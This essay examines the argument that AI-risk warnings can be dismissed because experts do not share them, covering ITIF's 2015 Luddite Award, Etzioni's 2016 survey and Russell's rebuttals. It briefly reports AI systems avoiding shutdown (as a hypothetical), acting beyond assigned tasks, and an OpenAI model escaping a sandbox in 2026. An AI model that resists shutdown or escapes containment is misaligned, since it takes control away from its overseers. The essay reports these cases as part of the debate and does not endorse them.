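# The "We're the Experts" Objection to AI Risk and Stuart Russell's Rebuttal

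## The objection and the 2015 Luddite Award

The expertise objection is the argument that people can dismiss warnings about advanced artificial intelligence (AI) because the warnings come from non-experts and experts do not share the worry. It became common in the mid-2010s, after the physicist Stephen Hawking and the entrepreneurs Elon Musk and Bill Gates had publicly described AI as a danger to humanity. Some AI researchers, companies and think tanks answered that these were the fears of outsiders. In January 2016 one such think tank, the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF) in Washington, gave its annual Luddite Award to AI "alarmists". Later that year Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle, surveyed distinguished AI researchers and reported that few of them saw a threat. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley,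 and co-author of the standard textbook on AI, wrote replies to both and devoted a chapter of his 2019 book *Human Compatible* to the wider dispute.

### The warnings of 2014 and 2015

Much of the alarm goes back to *Superintelligence* (2014) by the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom, who used the term for an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field. In *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), the political scientist Allan Dafoe and Russell traced the danger to the machine's objective. People would be deploying an optimizing system more intelligent than those who had specified what it should optimize, and they might not be able to undo the result. The machine would not have to hate people or form plans of its own. Russell had put it more simply at a public debate in 2015, reported by Medill (2015), a student news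 service at Northwestern University. If a system looks further ahead than you do and its goals are not exactly yours, "then you have a problem". Such a system could also foresee attempts to shut it down and avoid them. The argument does not depend on when superintelligence might arrive, and Bostrom expressly declined to argue that a breakthrough was near.

Musk, Hawking and Gates were blunter. Musk told an audience at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in 2014 that AI might be humanity's "biggest existential threat" and that its developers were "summoning the demon" (Leaf, 2017, *Elon Musk Fears A.I.*). An existential threat is one of extinction or some equally permanent loss. Hawking thought that full AI "could spell the end of the human race", because machines could redesign themselves far faster than biological evolution. Gates did not understand "why some people aren't concerned".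 *Many scientists dismiss the fear of robots* (Sherman, 2015) presented these remarks alongside the views of five academics and technologists who thought the worry overblown.

On 11 January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, released a more careful public statement, a letter signed by leading AI researchers (Galef, 2015, *AI Leaders Sign Open Letter*). *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015) recommended more research on making AI systems robust and beneficial: "our AI systems must do what we want them to do". It did not call for a ban or a pause, or mention extinction or superintelligence, and its most negative word was "pitfalls". Popular Science's *An Open Letter To Everyone Tricked Into Fearing Artificial Intelligence* praised the letter as even-handed and blamed the press for the horror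 stories that followed.

More than eleven thousand people have signed the letter. Besides Hawking, Musk and Bostrom, they include Russell, the deep learning pioneers Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun, the founders of the AI company DeepMind, and the then president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence. The signatures show that it wasn't only outsiders who wanted work on AI safety, but the text is so mild that signing it is poor evidence of alarm. Etzioni signed it, and so did Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research, who was among Sherman's five sceptics two months later. Horvitz said of the prospect of humans losing control of AI, "I fundamentally don't think that's going to happen."

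### The premises of the objection

Spelled out, the expertise objection has three premises:

1. The people who worry about advanced AI lack expertise in it.
2. The people who have that expertise do not worry.
3. Everyone else should defer to the experts, and so can dismiss the worry.

People seldom state the objection at this length. An editor's summary above an interview with Bengio, MIT Technology Review's *Will Machines Eliminate Us?* (2016), said that those who worry "are misunderstanding the state of computer science". A *Popular Science* headline from January 2015, one of the examples Russell (2019) collected in *Human Compatible*, states the whole argument in nine words: "Bill Gates fears AI, but AI researchers know better".

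An argument from authority can be legitimate. Most people rely on specialists for most of what they believe about vaccines or bridges, and they are right to. But the argument depends on accurate facts about the authorities. One ill-informed celebrity does not show that the people worried about AI lack expertise. That claim has to be true of nearly all of them, or at least of those whose arguments are central to the case for concern. Surveys are needed to establish whether the experts are unworried.

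Their reasons for being calm also matter. Jeff Hawkins, the founder of a machine intelligence company, told Sherman's readers that there would be no intelligence explosion and that people could easily change direction if a threat appeared. Michael Littman, a computer scientist at Brown University, found it unrealistic that computers would suddenly wake up and turn on us, which neither Bostrom nor Russell had predicted. Horvitz was confident because "we will be very proactive" about how AI systems are put into use. A layperson who defers to Horvitz would therefore conclude that the danger is manageable if people work on it, and such work is close to what the signatories of the open letter were asking for.

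The duty to defer has a further difficulty, because knowing how to build a system does not mean knowing what it will do to a society. Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, raised this point in 2015, although he also told his audience that worry about superintelligence was premature. According to FedScoop's *Is artificial intelligence a threat?*, he said, "You cannot leave this up to the AI researchers," and added, "We are an arrogant crew."

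### Ignorance and Luddism

A charge of Luddism alleges hostility to technology, while the expertise objection alleges ignorance of it. Neither implies the other, since an engineer may know a machine intimately and want it scrapped, and many enthusiasts could not explain how their telephones work. The two charges also call for different answers, because a doctorate in computer science rebuts the charge of ignorance but not the charge of hostility.

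The original Luddites understood the machines they broke. They were English textile workers of the early nineteenth century who took their name from Ned Ludd, a probably legendary machine-breaker. New machinery could make hosiery many times faster than they could, and MIT Sloan Management Review's *When the Luddites Fought Back* recounts how some of them raided mill owners, smashed the machines with sledgehammers and burned houses. Parliament made machine-breaking a capital crime in 1812. According to a 2023 Fortune article, the Luddites objected to the industrialists who were using the machines to take away their way of life, not to technology itself. The workers who lost most were often those with hard-won skills, and they saw correctly that the machines had made those skills worthless.

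The meaning of "Luddite" has since changed. *Fortune*'s examples of present usage are a person who cannot work out how to send emojis and a person who refuses on principle to use a payment app. Because the word now covers both incompetence with technology and hostility to it, it is easy to slide from one accusation to the other.

Etzioni made the slide in a remark about Musk and Hawking. People have taken fright at every new technology, Etzioni wrote, from the weavers who threw their shoes into mechanical looms to those who now fear killer robots, and the reaction has been "driven by not knowing what impact the new technology will have". Where knowledge gives out, "our fearful minds fill in the details". The weavers stand for resistance to machines, but the diagnosis is ignorance. Russell, in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong* (2019), quoted the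 passage both as a claim that concern arises from ignorance and as an accusation of Luddism, and rejected it on both counts. (Etzioni did not use the word "Luddite" in it.)

The remark very probably comes from an essay of 9 December 2014 in the online magazine *Backchannel*, which Russell cites in his notes to *Human Compatible* as an example of the argument that "experts know best". If so, the remark about the weavers came a full year before ITIF's award. Etzioni's list of writings at the University of Washington includes a *Backchannel* essay from that year under another title, "AI Won't Exterminate Us — it Will Empower Us".

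The essay also contained better arguments than the one about weavers. The university's computer science department (UW CSE) published extracts the same day in *It's Time to Intelligently Discuss Artificial Intelligence* (2014). Etzioni argued that the dystopian picture confuses intelligence with autonomy, as if a calculator might start doing sums on its own. He also pointed out that programs at the time could not pass a science test for nine-year-olds. Readers can examine these claims about machines without asking who is qualified to worry about AI.

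### ITIF's debate of June 2015

Before giving the award, ITIF held a public debate on the subject in Washington on 30 June 2015. It advertised the debate in *Are Super Intelligent Computers Really A Threat to Humanity?* (2015) with the question of whether the sky was "really falling". Krakovna (2015) listed the speakers in *ITIF panel on superintelligence with Russell and Soares*: Russell; Arkin; Manuela Veloso, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University; Nate Soares, then director of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the risks of advanced AI; and Robert Atkinson, ITIF's president.

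Nobody on the panel wanted AI research to stop. Soares said so, and complained only that billions of dollars a year went into making machines more capable and very little into making them conform to human goals. Soares argued that even a five percent chance of AI wiping out the human race would matter enormously. Russell said that whether AI became a threat depended on what people did about it beforehand. Veloso doubted that anyone would combine language, planning and the other separate abilities of AI in one system, and compared the risks to those of any other invention, such as the hair dryer. Atkinson supported spending on safety but, InsideSources reported, objected to talk in "apocalyptic terms". FedScoop reported that Atkinson accused some of the panelists of advocating Luddism.

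That accusation came from the head of a think tank. The panel's three computing professors disagreed with one another, as experts do when a question is open. According to the summary by ITIF, which organised the panel, *Will Super Intelligent Computers Become an Existential Threat to Humanity?* (2015), the speakers' estimates of when superhuman machines might arrive ranged from 5 to 150 years.

### The award

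ITIF had started its Luddite Awards a year earlier. ITIF (2015) presented the list for 2014 as a way to teach the public and policymakers why "Luddite opposition is profoundly mistaken". The winners that year were four American states that had stopped the car maker Tesla from selling directly to customers. A year after taking Tesla's side, ITIF treated the company's chief executive, Musk, as an offender.

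For the purposes of the award a Luddite is "someone who seeks to hold back the introduction of new technologies", in the definition that Price (2015), in *Tech think-tank calls Tesla's Elon Musk a 'luddite'*, quoted. ITIF (2015), in *The 2015 ITIF Luddite Award Nominees*, went further and described neo-Luddites as people who want a world "largely free of risk, innovation, or uncontrolled change", and whose weapon is bad ideas instead of the sledgehammer. ITIF (2015) announced ten nominees on 21 December 2015:

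- "alarmists", including Musk and Hawking, who tout an AI apocalypse;
- advocates of a ban on "killer robots", including Hawking and the linguist Noam Chomsky;
- Vermont and other states, for limiting automatic license plate readers;
- Europe, China and others, for favouring taxi drivers over car-sharing passengers;
- the American paper industry, for opposing electronic labelling;
- California's governor, for vetoing radio-frequency chips in driver's licenses;
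- Wyoming, for in effect outlawing citizen science;
- the Federal Communications Commission, for limiting broadband innovation;
- the Center for Food Safety, for fighting genetically improved food;
- Ohio and other states, for banning red light cameras.

After a month-long online vote, ITIF announced in January 2016 that the AI alarmists had come first with 27 percent. That was a clear lead in a field of ten, though nearly three in four voters had chosen another nominee. Anyone could vote, so the result didn't measure what AI researchers thought.

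In the passages of ITIF's report that Price and The Kurzweil Library's *AI 'alarmists' nominated for 2015 'Luddite Award'* (2015) reproduced, Atkinson begins with the expertise objection. He says that people who expect present systems to become so clever that they rule us "misunderstand what AI is and where it stands today". He puts fully autonomous machines, if they ever come, "more like a century than a decade" away. He also argues that talk of doom frightens the public and lawmakers, because no legislator wants to have sponsored the technology that destroyed the human race. Funding for AI research could then dry up, except for work on controlling AI, and society would forgo the productivity, jobs and wages that AI could bring.

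This argument is about the effects of speech, so it would count against a true warning as much as a false one. If the danger were real, hearing about it might be worth a smaller research budget. Atkinson therefore has to show that the danger is remote, but on that point ITIF simply declared that the matter "should not be debatable". Russell and the physicist Max Tegmark replied within three days of the nominations in *Think-tank dismisses leading AI researchers as luddites* (2015). They wrote that scientific questions are debatable by definition and that researchers' own estimates ranged from never to not very far off. ITIF's own panel had said much the same in June.

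Russell and Tegmark observed that AI had attracted more investment than ever in the two years since the debate intensified. That doesn't show what investment would have been without the warnings, but some of the new money came from people who were giving those warnings. Musk had put $10 million into research on keeping AI beneficial, and in December 2015 he and several associates founded OpenAI, then a non-profit laboratory, with a pledge of $1 billion.

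Atkinson saw that it was awkward to call Musk and Hawking Luddites. The award announcement reads, "Do we think either of them personally are Luddites? No, of course not." Atkinson called them "pioneers of science and technology" but faulted them for giving "aid and comfort" to a neo-Luddite mood in others. This concession removes the charge of hostility against the two best-known winners and leaves only the prediction about funding.

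Some reporters confused the award with the campaign against autonomous weapons. In July 2015 more than a thousand researchers and public figures had signed a separate open letter calling for a ban on such weapons, and ITIF listed that campaign separately. Bolton (2016), in *'Artificial intelligence alarmists' like Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking*, treated the winners as the signatories of the weapons letter, and Blum, in *The People Calling Elon Musk a Luddite Are Trolling the Future*, wrote that Musk and Hawking headed the "alarmists" because they had signed it. The mistake is understandable, since both men had signed both letters, but it makes ITIF's case look stronger. People who want to ban a weapon do seek to hold back a new technology, so they fit ITIF's definition, whereas the signatories of the January letter had asked for more research.

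Critics at the time mostly objected to the label. The technology site Gizmodo Australia distinguished between the two nominations and thought that ITIF had "gone too far" in calling AI alarmists neo-Luddites. Its writer argued that the billions being invested in AI proved Atkinson's fears were overstated, and that people should be able to warn of danger without being called neo-Luddites. In February 2016, *Spike those "Luddite" Awards*, a longer criticism on the Association for Computing Machinery's Ubiquity blog, compared the prize to the Golden Fleece Awards, which Senator William Proxmire used between 1975 and 1988 to mock supposedly wasteful public spending. Proxmire often targeted government-funded research. By one account, the fear of ridicule discouraged the risk-taking that discovery depends on, so a similar prize might harm the innovation that ITIF lobbies for.

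The blog's author had some sympathy for ITIF and agreed that many alarms, such as those about vaccines, were bogus. But the author argued that the honest response to a distorted worry is to point out the error, and that calling the worrier a Luddite is an ad hominem argument. The author also made ad hominem remarks in the same post, suggesting that ITIF was currying favour with the technology companies that fund it and observing that Atkinson had made no substantive contribution to science and technology.

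## Etzioni's 2016 survey of AAAI Fellows and the dispute over it

Unlike ITIF's online vote, Oren Etzioni's survey went only to recognised experts. In March 2016 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) sent his anonymous survey to 193 of its Fellows, researchers honoured for sustained contributions to the field, usually over at least ten years. The survey had one question, according to *Etzioni 2016 survey*, a summary by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI. Etzioni quoted Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, which includes wisdom, social skills and scientific creativity, and asked the Fellows when they thought "we" would achieve it. Eighty Fellows (41 percent) replied.

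| Answer | Share | People |
|---|---|---|
| In the next 10 years | 0% | 0 |
| In the next 10–25 years | 7.5% | 6 |
| In more than 25 years | 67.5% | 54 |
| Never | 25% | 20 |

### From dates to danger

MIT Technology Review published Etzioni's article about the results on 20 September 2016 under the headline "No, Experts Don't Think Superintelligent AI is a Threat to Humanity". By 2019 the magazine had toned this down to "Most Experts Say AI Isn't as Much of a Threat as You Might Think". Etzioni added the last two rows of the table to get 92.5 percent, or 74 people. He described anything more than 25 years away as "beyond the foreseeable horizon" and concluded that few experts see a threat.

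The addition is correct, but it combines the 54 Fellows who answered "more than 25 years," and so expect superintelligence, with the 20 who answered "never." Adding the 54 to the six who expect it sooner is just as valid, and by that count 60 of the 80 Fellows, or 75 percent, expect superintelligence some day.

The phrase "beyond the foreseeable horizon" was Etzioni's and not one of the survey's answers, but others soon treated it as the Fellows' own opinion. BioEdge's *What the experts think of malign superintelligence* reported that 92 percent of them held this view. But a Fellow who expected superintelligence in 30 years would have given the same answer as one who expected it in 500. Some did mean the longer period. One commented, "Way, way, way more than 25 years. Centuries most likely. But not never." Carmichael (2016), in *The Beginner's Guide to the A.I. Apocalypse, 2016 Edition*,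 an article based on an interview with Etzioni, wrote that many would have said "several centuries from now" if they could. That may be so, but the survey did not offer that option, so nobody can tell how many would have chosen it.

Choosing one band also hides how sure a person is. Someone who saw a 30 percent chance of superintelligence by 2041 and a 70 percent chance of it arriving later would naturally have answered "more than 25 years". Yet a 30 percent chance is enough to worry anyone who thinks the consequences might be terrible. In addition, 113 Fellows did not reply, and the 74 whose answers Etzioni relied on make up only 38 percent of those who received the survey.

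The biggest gap in Etzioni's argument is the last step, from late arrival to no threat. He didn't ask the Fellows whether superintelligence would be dangerous. A Fellow could expect it in 80 years and still fear what it would do to later generations, or could welcome it even if it were only 20 years away. The last step assumes that a distant event cannot be a threat, and the survey didn't ask the Fellows whether they believed that.

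### The reply by Dafoe and Russell

Allan Dafoe and Russell replied in the same magazine on 2 November 2016. The subtitle of Etzioni's article had invited readers to "ask the people who should really know" whether AI was a threat, a question Bostrom had asked experts. Dafoe and Russell began by objecting that Etzioni "did not ask anyone at all" about it.

Russell was also one of the 80 respondents, and had answered "more than 25 years", which by Etzioni's reckoning put him among the experts who saw no threat. Bostrom would have been counted with them too, since he had written that the experts in his own surveys gave too little weight to late arrival dates. Russell's case shows that the answer does not imply a lack of concern. It does not show how many of the other 53 who gave the same answer shared his worry, and some of them plainly did not.

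Dafoe and Russell then attacked the assumption that a distant risk is not a threat. By that logic, they wrote, people should also disregard the danger of a climate catastrophe and scold anyone who mentions it. The comparison is fair in that remoteness in time is no better a reason to dismiss one risk than the other. But the two risks differ greatly in how well people understand them, because climate scientists can measure warming that is already under way, whereas in 2016 nobody had a superintelligent machine to study.

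Whether researchers should work on a distant risk now depends on how long the work will take. If it takes 30 years to learn how to control a superintelligent machine, and the machine arrives in 35, researchers have to start within five years. A survey of arrival dates estimates only the second number. Because the date is uncertain, the average forecast matters less than the chance that the machine arrives before the research is finished. That chance may be uncomfortably large even if most experts expect a long wait.

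A reasonable argument for waiting until the design of a machine is clearer is that safety research may be wasted if nobody yet knows how to build the machine. Dafoe and Russell point out that in 1960 the mathematician Norbert Wiener clearly stated the problem of giving machines the right objectives, and that it was still unsolved in 2016. But very few people worked on the problem in those 56 years, so the delay is weaker evidence of its difficulty than it seems.

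Dafoe and Russell also warned about confident predictions. On 11 September 1933, Lord Rutherford, perhaps the world's most eminent nuclear physicist, called the idea of extracting energy from atoms "moonshine". Within a day, the physicist Leo Szilard had thought of a way to do it with a neutron-driven chain reaction. The story shows that a leading expert can be badly wrong about what is possible in their own field. But Dafoe and Russell chose it because Rutherford was wrong, so it can't show how often such experts are wrong. It also gives no reason to think superintelligence is near.

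Etzioni had also complained that gloomy forecasters forget the benefits of AI, such as fewer medical errors and car accidents. Dafoe and Russell replied that nobody accuses nuclear engineers of forgetting about cheap electricity when they study meltdowns. Bostrom expected enormous benefits if people succeeded in controlling AI.

### Müller and Bostrom's survey

Dafoe and Russell made one further claim, that Etzioni's results were "entirely consistent" with those Bostrom cites. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, set out in full the survey that Bostrom had already used in his book. Between November 2012 and May 2013 they questioned four groups:

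- participants in a 2011 conference on the philosophy and theory of AI, organised by the philosopher Vincent Müller (PT-AI);
- participants in two Oxford conferences on artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with broad abilities like a person's (AGI);
- members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence (EETN);
- the 100 most-cited living authors in AI (TOP100).

They asked by what year there would be a 10, 50 and 90 percent chance of "high-level machine intelligence", a machine able to carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human. They then asked respondents to assume that such a machine would exist and divide 100 percent among five possible long-run effects on humanity, from extremely good to extremely bad. The dates below are medians, and the last two columns are average probabilities.

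| Group | Replies | 10% chance | 50% chance | 90% chance | On balance bad | Extremely bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PT-AI | 43 of 88 (49%) | 2023 | 2048 | 2080 | 17% | 18% |
| AGI | 72 of 111 (65%) | 2022 | 2040 | 2065 | 12% | 24% |
| EETN | 26 of about 250 (10%) | 2020 | 2050 | 2093 | 13% | 6% |
| TOP100 | 29 of 100 (29%) | 2024 | 2050 | 2070 | 13% | 8% |
| All | 170 of 549 (31%) | 2022 | 2040 | 2075 | 13% | 18% |

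Dafoe and Russell are right about the dates. The most-cited group is the closest match to the AAAI Fellows, and its median date for a 50 percent chance of human-level machines was 2050. The group's median estimate of the chance that superintelligence would follow within 30 years was also 50 percent. People with these views would have ticked "more than 25 years" on Etzioni's form. The World Economic Forum's *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence* (2014) reported that this group strongly expected human-level machines within the century but found it very hard to say when.

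The two surveys' results match less closely on the answer "never". A quarter of Etzioni's respondents chose it, while only 7 of Müller and Bostrom's 170 said the chance of human-level machines would never reach 50 percent. These figures do not contradict each other, because Etzioni's Fellows were asked about machines far superior to the best human brains, a much higher standard than human-level.

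Expert opinion on danger is harder to check. In their abstract, Müller and Bostrom put the chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome at "about one in three", which is the 31 percent for all respondents. However, two thirds of the replies came from the PT-AI and AGI groups, who had attended conferences that Müller and Bostrom had organised or hosted and who were the most pessimistic about catastrophe. The most-cited researchers gave 21 percent. They were not alarmed, since they gave an average of 60 percent to a good or extremely good outcome, but they did see some threat, putting the chance of an "existential catastrophe" at 8 percent on average.

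According to Dafoe and Russell, more than half of the most-cited respondents saw at least a 15 percent chance of a bad or extremely bad effect. This group had 29 respondents, so "more than half" may mean only 15 people. Readers cannot confirm the claim from the published averages, which don't show how many people gave high estimates. For example, three respondents answering 77 percent would produce the 8 percent average for catastrophe even if the other 26 answered zero. Müller and Bostrom posted their raw data online, so Dafoe and Russell could have counted the individual answers there.

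The non-response objection to Etzioni's survey applies more strongly to Müller and Bostrom's, since 71 percent of the most-cited authors did not reply, compared with 59 percent of the Fellows. Some people refused on principle. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a well-known critic of AI and a keynote speaker at the PT-AI conference, wrote back that he "wouldn't think of responding to such a biased questionnaire". To find out what non-respondents thought, Müller and Bostrom picked 28 of them at random, 17 from the most-cited group, and pressed them by personal email. Three then answered. The two from the most-cited group expected human-level machines earlier than their colleagues did, which doesn't suggest that sceptics had stayed away, but two people are too few to show whether they had. Müller and Bostrom also compared only the predicted dates, not views on danger.

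Wording may have influenced both surveys. Müller and Bostrom invented the term "high-level machine intelligence" so that respondents would not associate the questions with any camp. But they partly undid this by telling the most-cited authors in the invitation that the answers would go into Bostrom's forthcoming book *Superintelligence: Paths, Dangers, Strategies*. Etzioni put both Bostrom's name and the word "superintelligence" into the question. Overall, Etzioni's sample was better because it included nearly three times as many eminent researchers, but Müller and Bostrom asked better questions. Unlike Etzioni, they asked about harm, as did later surveys of AI researchers.

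Experts were already divided on the danger four decades before Hawking and Musk spoke up. In 1973 the British AI pioneer Donald Michie reported a poll of 67 British and American computer scientists. Of those who answered a question about intelligent machines eventually taking over human affairs, about half thought the risk negligible and most of the others thought it substantial.

### Etzioni's response and later views

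Etzioni replied to Dafoe and Russell on the day their article appeared, and began with an apology. His September article had quoted an anonymous Fellow who called Bostrom "a professional scare monger" and was tempted to call him the "Donald Trump" of AI. Dafoe and Russell had objected that this was an ad hominem attack. Etzioni agreed that he should not have included the quotation. He had apologised to Bostrom by email, and Bostrom had accepted.

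Etzioni also insisted that scientists should judge claims about AI risk by data, and that the survey had offered data nobody else had. This was a fair point, because people had been making claims about what AI researchers believed based on a few interviews, and Etzioni had asked 193 of them. He agreed with his critics that the press had misrepresented Bostrom's work, and said of their remaining differences that "time will tell". He did not respond to the objection that the survey had no question about danger.

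Etzioni's own position in 2016 was milder than the headline. He told Carmichael that malevolent AI was "a reasonable thing to think about" on a scale of 50 or 100 years or more, but he denied that it was urgent. A commenter in an online discussion of his 2014 essay also pointed out that he had co-written a widely read paper on the long-term safety of AI in 1994, though it was not about superintelligence.

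Etzioni expected a long wait because of the limits of AI systems at the time. In Scientific American's *AI Is Not out to Get Us*, another interview from 2016, he explained that AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, had learned from 30 million positions, and that intelligence involved much more than problems with so much data to learn from. His institute had also offered $50,000 for a program that could pass an eighth-grade science exam. Thousands of teams competed, and none scored above 60 percent, even on the multiple-choice part.

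By 2020 Etzioni had turned this way of thinking into a test. In *How to know if artificial intelligence is about to destroy civilization*, also in MIT Technology Review, he proposed watching for warning signs, which he compared to the canaries miners used to detect gas. *New article from Oren Etzioni*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, lists them: programs that can formulate their own learning problems, fully self-driving cars, AI doctors, and limited versions of the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for human in conversation. Once one of these signs appeared, Etzioni thought, there would be "ample time" to design off-switches and decide what AI must not do.

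This is a better argument than the survey because Etzioni names the evidence that would change his mind and does not rely on anyone's credentials. He also concedes that concern would be reasonable after a canary had fallen. But the argument holds only if the interval between the first warning and human-level AI is longer than safety research takes, and Etzioni had no way of knowing either length. The forum post raised the more hopeful possibility that people who put self-driving cars and AI doctors into everyday use would already have had to solve smaller safety problems, though those solutions might not carry over to much more capable machines.

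Etzioni continued to argue against worrying in a podcast interview, Podknife's *The case against (worrying about) existential risk from AI*. By then, the episode's introduction described the worry as shared by "many of the most knowledgeable and experienced AI specialists", including people at the leading laboratories. That description is a problem for the expertise objection, whether or not Etzioni's arguments are sound.

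Etzioni's recent writing deals more with harms already visible. In *Bill Gates has the right diagnosis but the wrong prescription*, Etzioni (2026) agreed with Gates that AI was displacing young workers first and eroding the tax base that pays for the safety net, but rejected two of Gates's three remedies. Meanwhile, controlling AI had become a practical problem. In *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity*, Veiga (2026) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had both announced in July that some of their models had acted on their own, beyond their assigned tasks.

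Etzioni debated that summer's events with Max Tegmark, Russell's ally against ITIF in 2015, in a video for the New York Post. In *Where I agree with AI 'doomer' Max Tegmark*, published on 11 October, Etzioni (2026) writes that they disagreed over whether an OpenAI model's escape from a sandbox, a closed test environment, was rogue AI or human error. They agreed that companies cannot be left to regulate themselves and that AI systems should have only the access they need. Neither view requires believing in a coming catastrophe, but both are far from the public claim that the experts see no threat.

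### The forecast ten years on

The first time band in Etzioni's survey ended in March 2026. None of the 80 Fellows had expected superintelligence by then, and they were right by Bostrom's definition, which requires AI to surpass the best human minds in practically every field. AI now does so on some problems in mathematics. *Why would you ruin your career?* (*Live Science*, September 2026) reported that about 10,000 of OpenAI's AI agents had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, in 88 hours. But *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Epoch AI, November 2026) found that none of six recent models met the standard Epoch AI expects of its own employees on any task drawn from its work.

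The Fellows were right about the first ten years, but we can't infer from this which of them will be right about the rest. The six who chose the second band could still be proved right as late as March 2041.

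## Russell's rebuttal in Human Compatible, step by step

Russell answered Etzioni's survey at length in 2016 but gave it only an endnote in *Human Compatible* three years later. In Chapter 6, "The Not-So-Great AI Debate", he sorts the responses to AI risk into three groups. Some people deny that there is a problem, some accept it but argue against working on it, which Russell calls deflection, and some offer a quick fix, such as switching the machine off or sealing it in a box. The expertise objection comes last among the denials, on pages 152 to 154, under the heading "We're the experts". It is a claim about people, while most of the earlier denials are claims about machines, for example that superhuman AI is impossible or too far off to matter.

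Russell does not mention Etzioni's survey on those pages, and the endnote (number 18, page 313) only repeats a point from the 2016 reply. The omission matters because the survey was the best evidence on the other side, and the three examples Russell chose are easier to rebut.

### The three examples

One example is Etzioni's remark about the frightened weavers. Another is Popular Science's *Bill Gates Fears A.I., But A.I. Researchers Know Better* (2015), in which the journalist Erik Sofge reported that "genuine A.I. researchers" were not worried about superintelligence sneaking up on them. Russell points out on page 153 that Sofge had interviewed four researchers, all of whom had called the long-term safety of AI an important issue. They were Yann LeCun, Yoshua Bengio, and Dileep George and D. Scott Phoenix, who had founded Vicarious together.

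Sofge had picked the four for their experience with machine learning, not their opinions. He admitted that panic and caution differed only in degree, and that these scientists were "pondering" superintelligence, if only as a low priority. He gathered from Phoenix that Vicarious was doing nothing about it. The four were calmer than Musk, but they did not think the subject was nonsense. This is compatible with Russell's account, since people can think a problem is important and still leave it for later.

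The third example is a letter that David Kenny, a senior vice president at IBM, sent to the US Congress in June 2017. Gizmodo's *IBM Is Clueless About AI Risks* quoted it at length. Kenny wrote that people who "actually do the science of machine intelligence", and apply it as IBM had with its Watson system, understand that it does not support the "fear-mongering" in the AI debate. He dismissed the "fearful prophets" of mass unemployment and of an AI "overlord", and urged Congress to abandon any idea of taxing automation. The computer scientist Francesca Rossi applauded the letter and blamed needless fears on "some uninformed parties" and "some who should know better". The second phrase implies that some of the people raising these fears are experts, which weakens the objection.

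### Is it ad hominem?

Russell first replies that the objection is "really an ad hominem argument", an attempt to refute a message by discrediting the messengers. He is right not to rest his case on this, because a speaker's competence is part of the evidence when they offer only their word. Someone who hears Musk call AI an existential threat, and has no other reason to believe it, may fairly ask how much Musk knows about AI. Competence matters less when the speaker offers an argument, because listeners can examine it themselves.

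Philosophers of knowledge study how far laypeople can do that. In *Experts*, Alvin Goldman (2001) asked how a novice should choose between two specialists who disagree. He calls a statement "exoteric" if outsiders can check it and "esoteric" if only specialists can. He thinks much of an expert's argument is usually esoteric, so novices often have to judge the speakers instead. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, a later paper on the same question, also argues that novices have little hope of settling such an issue themselves, because experts have the advantage of training.

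The case for AI risk includes both claims that a layperson can judge and technical ones. Anyone can see why a very capable machine with the wrong objective would be dangerous. But whether future systems will pursue objectives single-mindedly is a technical question, and a layperson may well want an expert's opinion on it. So the objection is reasonable against a celebrity's unsupported assertion, but it is a bad excuse for not reading Bostrom or Russell.

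### Are the worried ignorant?

Russell then argues that the objection, taken at face value, is false. He begins with Musk, Hawking and Gates, who were all familiar with scientific reasoning, and notes that Musk and Gates had supervised and invested in AI research. This is the weakest part of the passage, because funding research does not make someone a specialist in it, and Hawking's field was cosmology.

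Alan Turing, I. J. Good, Norbert Wiener and Marvin Minsky are stronger examples because nobody could call them ignorant of computers. Turing, who laid the mathematical foundations of computing, wrote that at some stage "we should have to expect the machines to take control". Good, who worked with Turing at Bletchley Park, argued in the 1960s that a machine able to design better machines would set off an "intelligence explosion". However, all four were dead by 2019, and Turing died before the field of AI had a name. Atkinson, who complained that alarmists misunderstood where AI "stands today", could have answered that Turing never saw today's systems.

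Russell refers to the blogger Scott Alexander for examples of living researchers. Alexander's *AI Researchers On AI Risk*, posted on Slate Star Codex in May 2015, was partly a reply to the *Popular Science* article. It lists ten living researchers as well as Turing and Good. To qualify, they had to be eminent professors or respected scientists in industry, work on AI, and have made strong statements about "a near-term singularity and/or extreme risk from superintelligent AI". The singularity is the supposed point at which machines begin to improve themselves and surpass human intelligence.

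Because of the "and/or", the list includes people who were not afraid. The roboticist Hans Moravec expected machines to replace humanity and welcomed the prospect, and Russell quotes him on page 144 as an example of an attitude he rejects. Others on the list were clearly concerned. David McAllester, who had chaired an AAAI panel on the long-term control of AI, called the singularity an "incredibly dangerous scenario". Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, wrote that a superintelligent machine would come close to absolute power, and that careful preparation might avert disaster.

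Even a perfect list of worried experts would refute only the claim that no experts worry. The list could be accurate even if 95 percent of AI researchers were calm. The title of Russell's magazine version of the chapter is almost a concession of this point, since it begins "Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry".

Alexander did not think the two camps were far apart. LeCun, probably the best-known sceptic, considered an AI uprising very unlikely and very distant, but added that "we still need to think about it, design precautionary measures, and establish guidelines". Alexander thought sceptics and believers both wanted a few bright people to start working on the problem, and neither wanted panic or a ban on research. According to Slate Star Codex's *Book Review*, Russell ends his survey of the debate with this observation.

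### The warnings of 2023 to 2026

The list now includes many of the people who build the most advanced systems. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton, Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it, but LeCun did not.

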